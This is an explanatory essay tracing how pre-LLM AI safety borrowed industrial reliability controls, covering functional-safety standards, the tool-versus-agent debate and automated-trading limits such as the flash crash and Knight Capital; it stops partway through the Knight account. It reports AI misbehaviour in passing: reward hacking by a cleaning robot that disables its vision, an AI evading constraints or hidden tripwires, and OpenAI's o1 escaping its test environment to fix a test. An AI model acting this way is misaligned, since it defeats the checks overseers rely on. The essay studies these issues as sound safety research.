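# AI safety as tool reliability: industrial controls before large language models, and which of their assumptions failed

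## How engineers define failure and safety

Between about 2010 and 2022, most practical work on AI safety followed the tool-reliability framing, the view that AI risk is mainly the risk of a purpose-built tool malfunctioning and that engineers should manage it as they do with other machines. The tools were narrow systems, meaning software that a developer builds and tests for one task, such as routing orders to a stock exchange or detecting pedestrians. Companies capped what the software could do, gave operators a stop switch, ran a second program to check the first, tested before release, kept a person on watch, and kept an older version ready to restore.

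The main concern has since become general-purpose models, usually large language models, which can do many tasks their developers never listed in advance. It is far from obvious that controls for a pedestrian detector also work for these models. That depends on what the controls assumed, and many of those assumptions come from safety engineering. Safety engineers had defined failure and safety for railways, chemical plants and factory machines well before anyone applied the terms to machine learning.

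### Faults, failures and safe states

Take a robot arm that lifts car doors onto an assembly line. A fence surrounds the arm, with one opening for maintenance, and a beam of light crosses the opening. If someone walks in and breaks the beam, the controller cuts the power to the motors.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong speed for one of a robot arm's rarely used movements. This defect is a fault, and it stays dormant for months because the arm never makes that movement. Then a new car model arrives, the controller loads the wrong value, and the arm swings twice as fast as it should. The swing is a failure, the moment the system stops doing what its designers specified. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the fault and the failure, defining it as the part of the system's state that may lead to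 a failure. Here, the error is the wrong number in memory. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the number before the arm moves.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The fast arm is a hazard even when nobody is close enough to be hurt. A safe state is one in which the system can do no further harm, which for the arm means standing still with the brakes on. Fail-safe design ensures that the system enters a safe state when it breaks down. On the arm, springs hold the brakes shut and only an electric current can open them, so a power cut or a severed cable stops the arm just as the light beam does.

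Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and "fail-stop" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. For the robot arm, fail-stop is also fail-safe. This isn't true of an aircraft's flight controls, because a control computer that halts in mid-air does not leave the aircraft in a safe state.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning signal from those that do not. The detector that should give the warning can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning of a real failure. The specification can also be wrong. If the designers had specified the dangerous speed on purpose, the arm would meet its specification and still injure someone. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, with the fault in the specification, and they concede that people may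 recognise it only afterwards, from the consequences. Most practical controls use the narrower definition of failure, a departure from the specification, because a specification gives a test something to check against.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

The light beam, its wiring, the controller and the brakes together perform a safety function, an action that has to work on demand to keep the risk acceptable. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the basic international standard on functional safety, IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000, and a second edition in 2010. A short guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) illustrates the limits of the term with an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the current before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant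 insulation protects against the same hazard but does not count as functional safety, because it does not have to react to anything.

An engineer who applies the standard must decide what the safety function has to do and how reliably it must do it. IEC's own example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The engineer uses a hazard analysis to define the safety function, which cuts power to the motor and brakes the blade to a stop within one second when the cover lifts by 5 mm or more. The engineer then uses a risk assessment to set the safety integrity level (SIL), based on how bad the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often somebody lifts the cover. The example requires SIL 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

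Each level stands for a permitted rate of dangerous failure. For a function that runs continuously, or that the machine needs more than once a year, the bands are these (the last column converts them into years of uninterrupted running):

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
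| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For functions needed less often, the standard uses the probability of failure each time the function is needed, which at SIL 4 is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

These figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn relay or a burnt-out sensor. Software does not wear out. Every copy of the robot's program contains the wrong speed from the first day, and engineers call this kind of fault systematic. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), accepts that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it lets a manufacturer that has met all the requirements claim the target rate anyway. Adler and Klaes's *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing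 AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that, as a result, the standards never specify how effective the safety measures for software have to be. A SIL for software records how carefully people built it and is not a measured failure rate.

Machine learning fits this scheme badly. Adler and Klaes estimate that models for common classification tasks have error rates between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual remedies. These rates are at least ten times what SIL 4 allows, though the comparison is rough because not every misclassification is dangerous.

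The second edition, still in force, barely covers AI. One row in its software tables marks AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that AI may compromise properties such as simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. It also describes similar rules for nuclear plants and aircraft as bans. This account overstates what the row covers. According to *AI at work* (2021), the row concerns AI functions that correct errors, and the standard is neutral on these at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likewise reads the standard as referring to AI that corrects a fault or reconfigures a control system after one. On this reading, the row does not cover a neural network that looks for people near a robot.

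The third edition is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and should fill part of the gap. It uses three technology classes: with existing techniques, engineers can develop and review class I software fully, class II only in part, and class III not at all. The draft covers class I and, with extra requirements, class II. Meanwhile, designers can keep the AI out of the safety function. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), for example, the AI gives operators a better picture of a leak, while a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection.

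### What machine learning borrowed

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made the most explicit transfer of these ideas to AI. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), he took a definition of safety and four strategies for achieving it from the engineering literature, chiefly from work by Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, and looked for a machine-learning counterpart to each. In his view, machine-learning systems might be merely tools or might soon surpass human abilities, but in either case they are parts of larger systems that may need safety engineering.

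On this definition, safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm, which engineers can calculate when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under epistemic uncertainty, some or all of those probabilities are unknown because engineers lack knowledge that could in principle be obtained. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works as long as the heat shows through their clothing, so engineers would learn little about how it performs with thick winter jackets from a failure rate measured with summer overalls.

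Ordinary machine learning addresses only risk. Training looks for a function h that minimises R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], the expected loss L between the prediction h(X) and the true answer Y. Since the real distribution of cases is unknown, the developer instead minimises the average loss over a set of training examples. Varshney objects that those examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, or may include none from rare regions, where the output then depends on assumptions built into the model. A low average loss is also less reassuring when a hospital will use the model on only a handful of patients, and L measures prediction error rather than injury.

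*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by not using hydrogen in an airship. In machine learning, it means using models that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome rather than just correlate with it. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. Because the model consisted of readable rules, the team noticed that some of its predictors came from contracts that tied employees of acquired companies to IBM for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the old data but would not have held in future.

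*Safety reserves* are the margin between the load a structure can bear and the load its designers expect. The counterpart in machine learning is a model that does tolerably well under the worst plausible conditions. The developer chooses the model h that minimises the largest value of R(h, θ)/R*(θ) over all conditions θ, where R(h, θ) is the model's loss under θ and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model the developer could choose if they knew θ. Varshney and Alemzadeh also apply the idea to fairness, with a rule that caps the expected harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else.

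A fuse is the standard example of *safe fail* because it breaks and leaves the circuit harmless. A machine-learning model can fail safely through the "reject option", declining to predict and passing the case to a person. In the resignation project, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion resembled nobody else in the data, and such cases went to manual inspection. The reject option depends on the model's confidence, which is usually measured by the distance from the boundary between two classes. Varshney warns that this distance is fairly meaningless in regions without training data, so a model can be most confident where it has the least evidence. Handing a case to a person also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that only something like the dead man's switch on a train will work at the scale of milliseconds.

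*Procedural safeguards*, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside the core of the system. Varshney's examples for machine learning are interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes when setting up a model, and open data that outsiders can check.

Machinery engineers rank safety measures. Under the standard EN ISO 12100, as Adler and Klaes explain, a manufacturer first designs hazards out, then adds protective mechanisms such as a light barrier, and only then relies on warnings. But designing a hazard out can make a machine less productive. For example, a gripper that can only move slowly is safe but gets less done. Letting it move faster when nobody is near gets more done, but makes its safety depend on software that can detect people. Much of the pressure to put AI into safety functions comes from this trade-off.

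### Fast failures and a period with soft edges

A system is fast-failing if its failures show within seconds to hours, where they happen, and investigators can trace them to a cause. Examples include the robot arm and the faulty trading software that ruined the US firm Knight Capital in under an hour in 2012. For Varshney and Alemzadeh, harm is a safety issue when its effect on people is immediate. If an algorithm shows someone adverts for worse-paid jobs and that person ends up poorer years later, they regard the consequence as "delayed and only hypothetical" and do not class it as a safety issue. They are not fully consistent, because they treat loan approval as a safety matter even though a lender may wait years for a borrower to default and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

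The dates are also approximate. The second edition of IEC 61508 makes 2010 a convenient start, but dead man's switches are much older, and the committee work behind the definitions of fault and failure began in 1980. The period ends roughly in 2022. Rueß and Burton wrote in *Safe AI* that February that traditional safety engineering was reaching a turning point, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. The older work continued, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, still found limited information on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems.

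Rueß and Burton also wrote down what the traditional methods depend on: a responsible human to fall back on, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, a well-defined setting, and a complete specification before operation. An automated emergency brake already breaks the first condition, because it has to act faster than any driver could. Add what limits, stop switches, monitors and rollback need in order to work, and the tool-reliability framing rests on eight assumptions:

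1. A number fixed in advance can cap the harm.
2. Stopping the system is safe, and nothing opposes the stop.
3. A simple check can recognise danger.
4. The developer knows the system's purpose in advance.
5. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.
6. A person can step in when something goes wrong.
7. Failures show quickly, and operators can undo them.
8. Harm comes from malfunction.

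## The case for treating AI risk as a reliability problem, and the dissent of the time

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that people could lose control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Over the next year, well-known figures from outside computer science spread the warning. Most AI researchers were sceptical. They worried more about systems already used in cars, hospitals and markets, which failed in ordinary ways that engineers partly understood.

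Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz put this view forward in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), which urged computer scientists to concentrate on near-term risks from software that makes high-stakes decisions. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Horvitz, a former president, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond.

### Five classes of risk

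Dietterich and Horvitz start with bugs, and want AI developers to test their software as carefully as engineers already test autopilot and spacecraft software. They expect this to be harder for AI, because developers must also vouch for behaviour that a system has learned from data, and because a car or household robot will meet situations that nobody foresaw. They therefore suggest a "meta-level process", or runtime monitor. This separate program would continually observe the system as it runs, check its behaviour against the designer's core intentions, and intervene or raise an alert if something is wrong.

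A monitor needs a standard to check a system against. For a robot arm, a maximum speed may be enough. But Dietterich and Horvitz also describe a class of risks they call the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a system carries out an instruction too literally. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to drive at 125 mph. Dietterich and Horvitz want the car to work out what people intend, and to stop and ask when it is unsure. A monitor that enforced those intentions would have to infer them about as well as the car does, so it would no longer be simple.

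They see many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on the car that drives too fast. This is a large part of their case for starting with present systems. If the distant danger is a bigger version of a familiar one, work on the familiar one is useful whether or not the distant one arrives.

The other classes are cyberattacks, shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects. An attacker might corrupt the training data or change a system's trade-offs. Shared autonomy is risky because control can pass quickly from machine to person, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot after not paying close attention may misjudge the situation. The socioeconomic class covers jobs and the distribution of wealth. It fits the tool-reliability framing badly, since a machine that works perfectly can still put people out of work. Dietterich and Horvitz leave this class largely to economic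 policy.

They judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", and thought an AI system that repeatedly designed a smarter successor would run into the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Even so, they wanted researchers to study the possibility, and to develop safety practices if the risk proved significant. They also pointed out that even a system that was not very intelligent could do great harm if someone gave it control of weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules, without careful oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

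### The White House takes up the argument

Both men spoke at two workshops in June 2016. Carnegie Mellon University held a technical workshop on 27 June and co-hosted a public one with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy the next day. In the announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016), the organisers wrote that many technical leaders now saw confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. They gave the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night.

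Most speakers on the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) were academics. The government also sent people from the White House and from its defence and intelligence research agencies, and Uber and the car-parts maker ZF joined a panel on safety engineering. Dario Amodei came from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Richard Mallah represented the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term risks from AI.

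The White House published its conclusions in October, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council reported that speakers repeatedly asked AI developers to learn from the people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. Those engineers know how to verify a design, manage risk and make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, recommended that developers make a long list of possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for each. This is practical advice for a system with one job, but the list is much harder to write when nobody knows what people will use the system for.

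The council did not expect general AI, which it defined as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, for at least decades, and wrote in its covering letter that such a system was very unlikely within 20 years. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the worries were justified. It argued that work on today's security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to deal with later ones, and that the government would also pay for some research on longer-term capabilities.

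This argument assumes that there is plenty of time and that lessons from narrow systems carry over to general ones. The public comments that the White House had collected that summer show how much people disagreed about the second assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI, reprints a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. AAAI wrote that loss of control of AI is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems", but it also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. The US Chamber of Commerce went further and called fears of rogue AI a misunderstanding, arguing that AI works within the parameters that people permit.

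Andrew Critch of MIRI disagreed. He wrote that a powerful system might find clever ways around the constraints people set, so its developers need the habits of computer security, where people search for ways to break their own defences. Machine-learning researchers more often build something and see what happens. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) argues that a failure of narrow AI is about as serious as a security breach, but that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance to recover. If that is right, learning from accidents would not work for the systems whose failures would be most serious.

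The council's forecast has ten years left to run, but its reasoning is already outdated. The council described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and explained in a footnote that generalising from any one application had been infeasible because each needed separate methods. By 2026 a single model could translate, write software and prove theorems.

### Accidents without a bug

Amodei had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Olah and other colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the council quoted its list of problems at length. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. Amodei and his colleagues thought talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation, and they preferred problems that researchers could already study by experiment. Their running example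 is a robot that cleans offices.

| What went wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Cannot ask about every object it might throw away |
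| The learning process goes wrong | Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The learning process goes wrong | Distributional shift | Uses habits from the office on a factory floor |

Safe exploration and distributional shift are reliability problems in the usual sense, because the designer has chosen the right objective and the system falls short of it. Side effects, by contrast, come from a wrong objective. If the designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across the room, a robot that knocks over a vase on the way has still done what its objective requires. Amodei and colleagues note that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Avižienis and colleagues would call this a fault in the specification, which testing the robot against that specification will not find.

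The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains too many things to list, so Amodei and colleagues look for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the room, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot with this penalty would try to stop all change, including changes people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's current plan with the future if it did nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Flight-control engineers have the same trouble defining a safe state.

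Another option is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future state of the world, or roughly how precisely the agent can determine what happens next. Amodei and colleagues show that it fails as a safety limit. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent whose every move somebody writes down scores the maximum, even if it affects nothing else. The penalty could also give a robot a reason to break the vase now, to remove the option of breaking it later.

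The paper therefore belongs to two traditions. Its vocabulary of accidents and its attention to testing and robustness come from engineering, but Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI had already studied several of the problems more philosophically. Later writers have read the paper in different ways. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) discusses it under long-term risks from general AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents it as an account of accidents, but warns that developers cannot rely on software safety engineering alone.

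### Tools and agents

Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, and worried more about those that control things directly. Four years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had based a safety strategy on the same distinction. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. He objected that the institute had neglected a safer design (reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, 2012).

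Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two instructions:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, based on data set D.
2. *Tool:* summarise the calculation for the user. *Agent:* carry out A.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software and choose the tool version. A tool may misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it has no goal that would lead it to trick the user. If it needs more data, it can explain why and leave the decision to a person. He expected general AI to work this way by default, and thought such a tool might even help researchers solve the problem of safe goals.

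Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His main objection was that "summarise the calculation for the user" contains an unstated hard problem, because the program needs some measure of a good explanation to choose what to tell the user. A measure based on how accurately the user then predicts the outcome would reward a gloomy forecast that makes itself come true, while one based on how good the outcome is would reward a useful falsehood. He also argued that people cannot always check the answer. For example, a system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

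Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders, all without a person approving each action. People notice the software that communicates with them, but most software acts without approval because getting it is usually not worth the effort.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that human review limits how much faster software can make a process. If review initially takes a share *h* of the time for each decision, and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which can never exceed 1/*h*. When review takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer. The reviewer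 may also stop adding much. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 the human contribution increasingly consisted of mistakes, including wrong clicks.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem. An agent can always decline to act and just report, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This argument is about performance and doesn't account for the harm a wrong action could do. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents. *Tools want to become agents* argues more briefly for a similar conclusion. If someone asks a tool for the best plan, the most capable resource available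 for carrying it out may be the AI itself.

The most developed alternative came from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected general AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, including the development of new services. Agents exist in this model, but they "are not central, they are products" (Drexler, quoted in Effective Altruism, 2018). A translation service might need vast knowledge of the world and still only translate text. Because developers build each product for a specific purpose and keep development separate from use, they can test it extensively before release.

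Drexler also had an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation. He argued that a system that maximises results has an incentive to talk the client into accepting its plan, while one that estimates each plan's results on the assumption that the client adopts it does not. He conceded that competition might still favour advice that is dangerously appealing. He also argued that the speed of markets and battlefields would push people to hand over tactical decisions, but that strategic decisions, where more is at stake, allow time for a person to weigh the advice. He warned, too, that AI services could make it easier to build dangerous agents.

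### What developers went on to build

The first widely used chatbots resembled Karnofsky's tools in that they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. But the separation he relied on, between producing an answer and acting on it, also made it easy to replace the person with software. Developers connected the same models to web browsers, files and command lines, and by 2026 agents were among the leading companies' main products. A reader who commented on Karnofsky's argument in 2012 had predicted this, writing that the technology for a general tool would also be the technology for a general agent.

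Branwen's economic argument has therefore held up best. Yudkowsky now makes the same argument, that companies build agents because customers want them, in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares. The supplement also mentions an evaluation in which OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Branwen's claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because large language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. Branwen replies that learning to imitate people is a way of learning to act, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent after training on prediction alone.

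Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both pictured a program with an explicit parameter to maximise. A large language model's code contains no such parameter, and nobody can read the second instruction and confirm that it only displays the answer. This weakens Karnofsky's assurance that a tool has no reason to mislead, and makes Yudkowsky's plan to examine the mathematics of a goal hard to apply.

Drexler expected specialised systems, but developers built general-purpose models that offer many services at once. That removes much of the safety benefit he saw in testing a stable product made for a specific purpose. Other parts of his model fit better. Developers mostly train a model before they release it, and they often combine several agents with limited roles. People still set the goals in most uses, as he predicted for strategic decisions, although tactical and strategic decisions become harder to separate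 as agents take on longer tasks.

### Which way the influence ran

Almost every control that the reliability camp recommended already existed in another industry. The authors generally acknowledged this.

| Control | Where engineers already used it | Who recommended or discussed it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful testing and validation | Autopilot and spacecraft software | Dietterich and Horvitz |
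| Runtime monitor | Conventional software and robots | Dietterich and Horvitz |
| Mathematical proof of safety | US aircraft collision avoidance | Amodei and colleagues |
| Safety case | Aircraft, power plants and bridges | National Science and Technology Council |

Not all of these transfers worked. Amodei and colleagues admired the proof for the collision-avoidance system but noted that such proofs are often infeasible for modern machine learning.

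The AI debate added the possibility that a system might work around its controls. In an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from expected norms. The light beam around a robot arm does much the same job, except that Tallinn's tripwires had to stay hidden from the AI.

Some of the best-known examples in AI commentary were borrowed from outside AI. In a 2015 essay for Edge, the writer Nicholas Carr called Knight Capital's trading losses, which came from an accident in ordinary trading software, a preview of the dangers of autonomous software. Branwen uses the same case. Neither essay is evidence that worries about AI changed how brokers controlled their systems.

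The influence on funding is easier to trace. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on as grants. A grant from the institute's 2015 programme supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. The White House then quoted the paper's five problems and recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". Money given out of concern about very advanced AI had thus helped fund research that reached a government document within about a year. The recommendation did not bind any company, and it may owe as much to AAAI, which had asked for a discipline of that name in its own submission. X, Google's experimental laboratory, told the White House that the five problems were the right ones for innovators to keep in mind, but this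 doesn't show that X changed its practice.

The legal approach to AI drew mainly on existing product regulation. The National Science and Technology Council advised policymakers to start with the rules that already covered a product and consider whether AI required changes to them. Under this approach, the Department of Transportation remained responsible for regulating self-driving cars. It was building expertise and planned to allow more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

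## Pre-set limits in automated trading

A pre-set limit is a number, fixed in advance, that an automated check stops a system from exceeding. Trading firms applied such limits to very fast software years before anyone set budgets for AI agents. The failures are unusually well documented because regulators investigated them and published their findings.

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before the exchange receives them. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and adopted it that November. The "flash crash" of May 2010 cannot have prompted the proposal, which came first.

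### How a hard limit works

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate an earlier order.

Suppose a broker's software receives an order to buy 2,000 shares at $50, and the last trade was at $49.80. The broker has decided to accept prices within 10% of the last trade, orders of up to 5,000 shares, and a total exposure of up to $2 million. The software passes the order only if all three of these hold:

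- |p − m| / m ≤ 0.10
- q ≤ 5,000
- E + pq ≤ $2,000,000

Here p is the order's price, m is the last market price and q is the number of shares. E is the total value of the firm's holdings and its unfilled orders. Unfilled orders count because they might all go through before the firm can cancel them.

The order's price and size are fine. If E is $1.5 million, the order brings the total to $1.6 million and passes. If E is $1.95 million, the same order would bring the total to $2.05 million, so the software rejects it. The check's strength is that it works the same way whether the order comes from a customer, a typing error or a bug, so nobody has to predict what will go wrong.

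Traders call this a hard limit, or hard block. A soft limit only displays a warning, which the trader can override.

Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds but lets the broker choose the numbers. The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, so customers who trade through it cannot raise them. It must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

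### The flash crash

A broker's limits protect that broker but can make things worse for everyone else. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in less than half an hour. The collapse began at 2:32 pm, when a large investor started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. IT Brew puts their value at $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Limiting sales to a share of volume was the wrong limit because volume also rises in a panic, and the algorithm sold twice as fast whenever volume doubled.

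In an October speech about the investigation, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) explained that traders had offers open on the morning of May 6 to buy about 100,000 contracts. By 2:40 pm, offers had dropped to 15,000 contracts, and some four minutes later to about 1,000. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

The futures exchange had a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. It stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, after which prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that its limits and pauses had worked as designed. The company had an interest in saying so, but the timing of the recovery supports its claim.

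Shares had no trading pause that applied on every exchange, and many kept falling. Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its lowest point. Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds.

When investigators asked trading firms why they had stopped buying, many said they had reached their own limits on positions, risk or losses. Others said they did not trust the prices on their screens. David Lauer, who was working on a high-frequency trading floor that day, told a Senate subcommittee that his firm withdrew immediately because it did not know what was happening and had no obligation to stay (Senate Banking Committee, *Computerized Trading*, 2012). Stopping was a safe state for each firm but not for the market, because it removed firms that would otherwise have been buying.

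Lauer thought high-frequency traders had made the crash dramatically worse. Berman found no evidence that they directly caused the wave of selling or that they steadied prices, but said that they "did ride that wave down".

The United States already had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market. The exchanges adopted it in October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash, and it had halted trading only once, in 1997, according to the Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012). It did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%.

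Regulators and exchanges responded with new limits. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* and Berman's speech give the details:

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pause (June 2010) | A stock moves 10% or more within five minutes | Trading in that stock stops for five minutes |
| Price band (approved May 2012) | A trade would fall outside a band around the stock's average price over the past five minutes | The trade cannot happen; if the price does not return within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes |
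| Market-wide breaker (revised May 2012) | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| Market-wide breaker (revised May 2012) | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | All trading stops until the next day |

The price band replaced the single-stock pause, which began only after somebody had traded at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set it off. A band blocks trades at extreme prices. If a stock has averaged $40 and its band is 5%, nobody can sell it for less than $38.

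The market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Jay Woods, a former floor governor of the New York Stock Exchange, told IT Brew that a fall like October 1987's, when the Dow lost 22% in a day, can never happen again because trading now stops at 20%. That is roughly true of a single day, but prices can fall further the next morning. It is hard to say how far prices would have fallen in 2020 without the halts.

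### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Price bands limit the prices at which a stock can trade, but they do little to protect a broker whose software buys and sells the wrong shares at ordinary prices. Software at Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made such trades on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs that morning's events in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

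Knight's order router, SMARS, sent out smaller "child" orders to fill each customer's order (the "parent"). It had once used a function called Power Peg, in which a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders when the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The function would now keep sending child orders after the parent was filled, but nothing triggered this fault for seven years.

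In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that handled small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

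The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of staff before the market opened on 1 August, starting at about 8:01 am. The e-mails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

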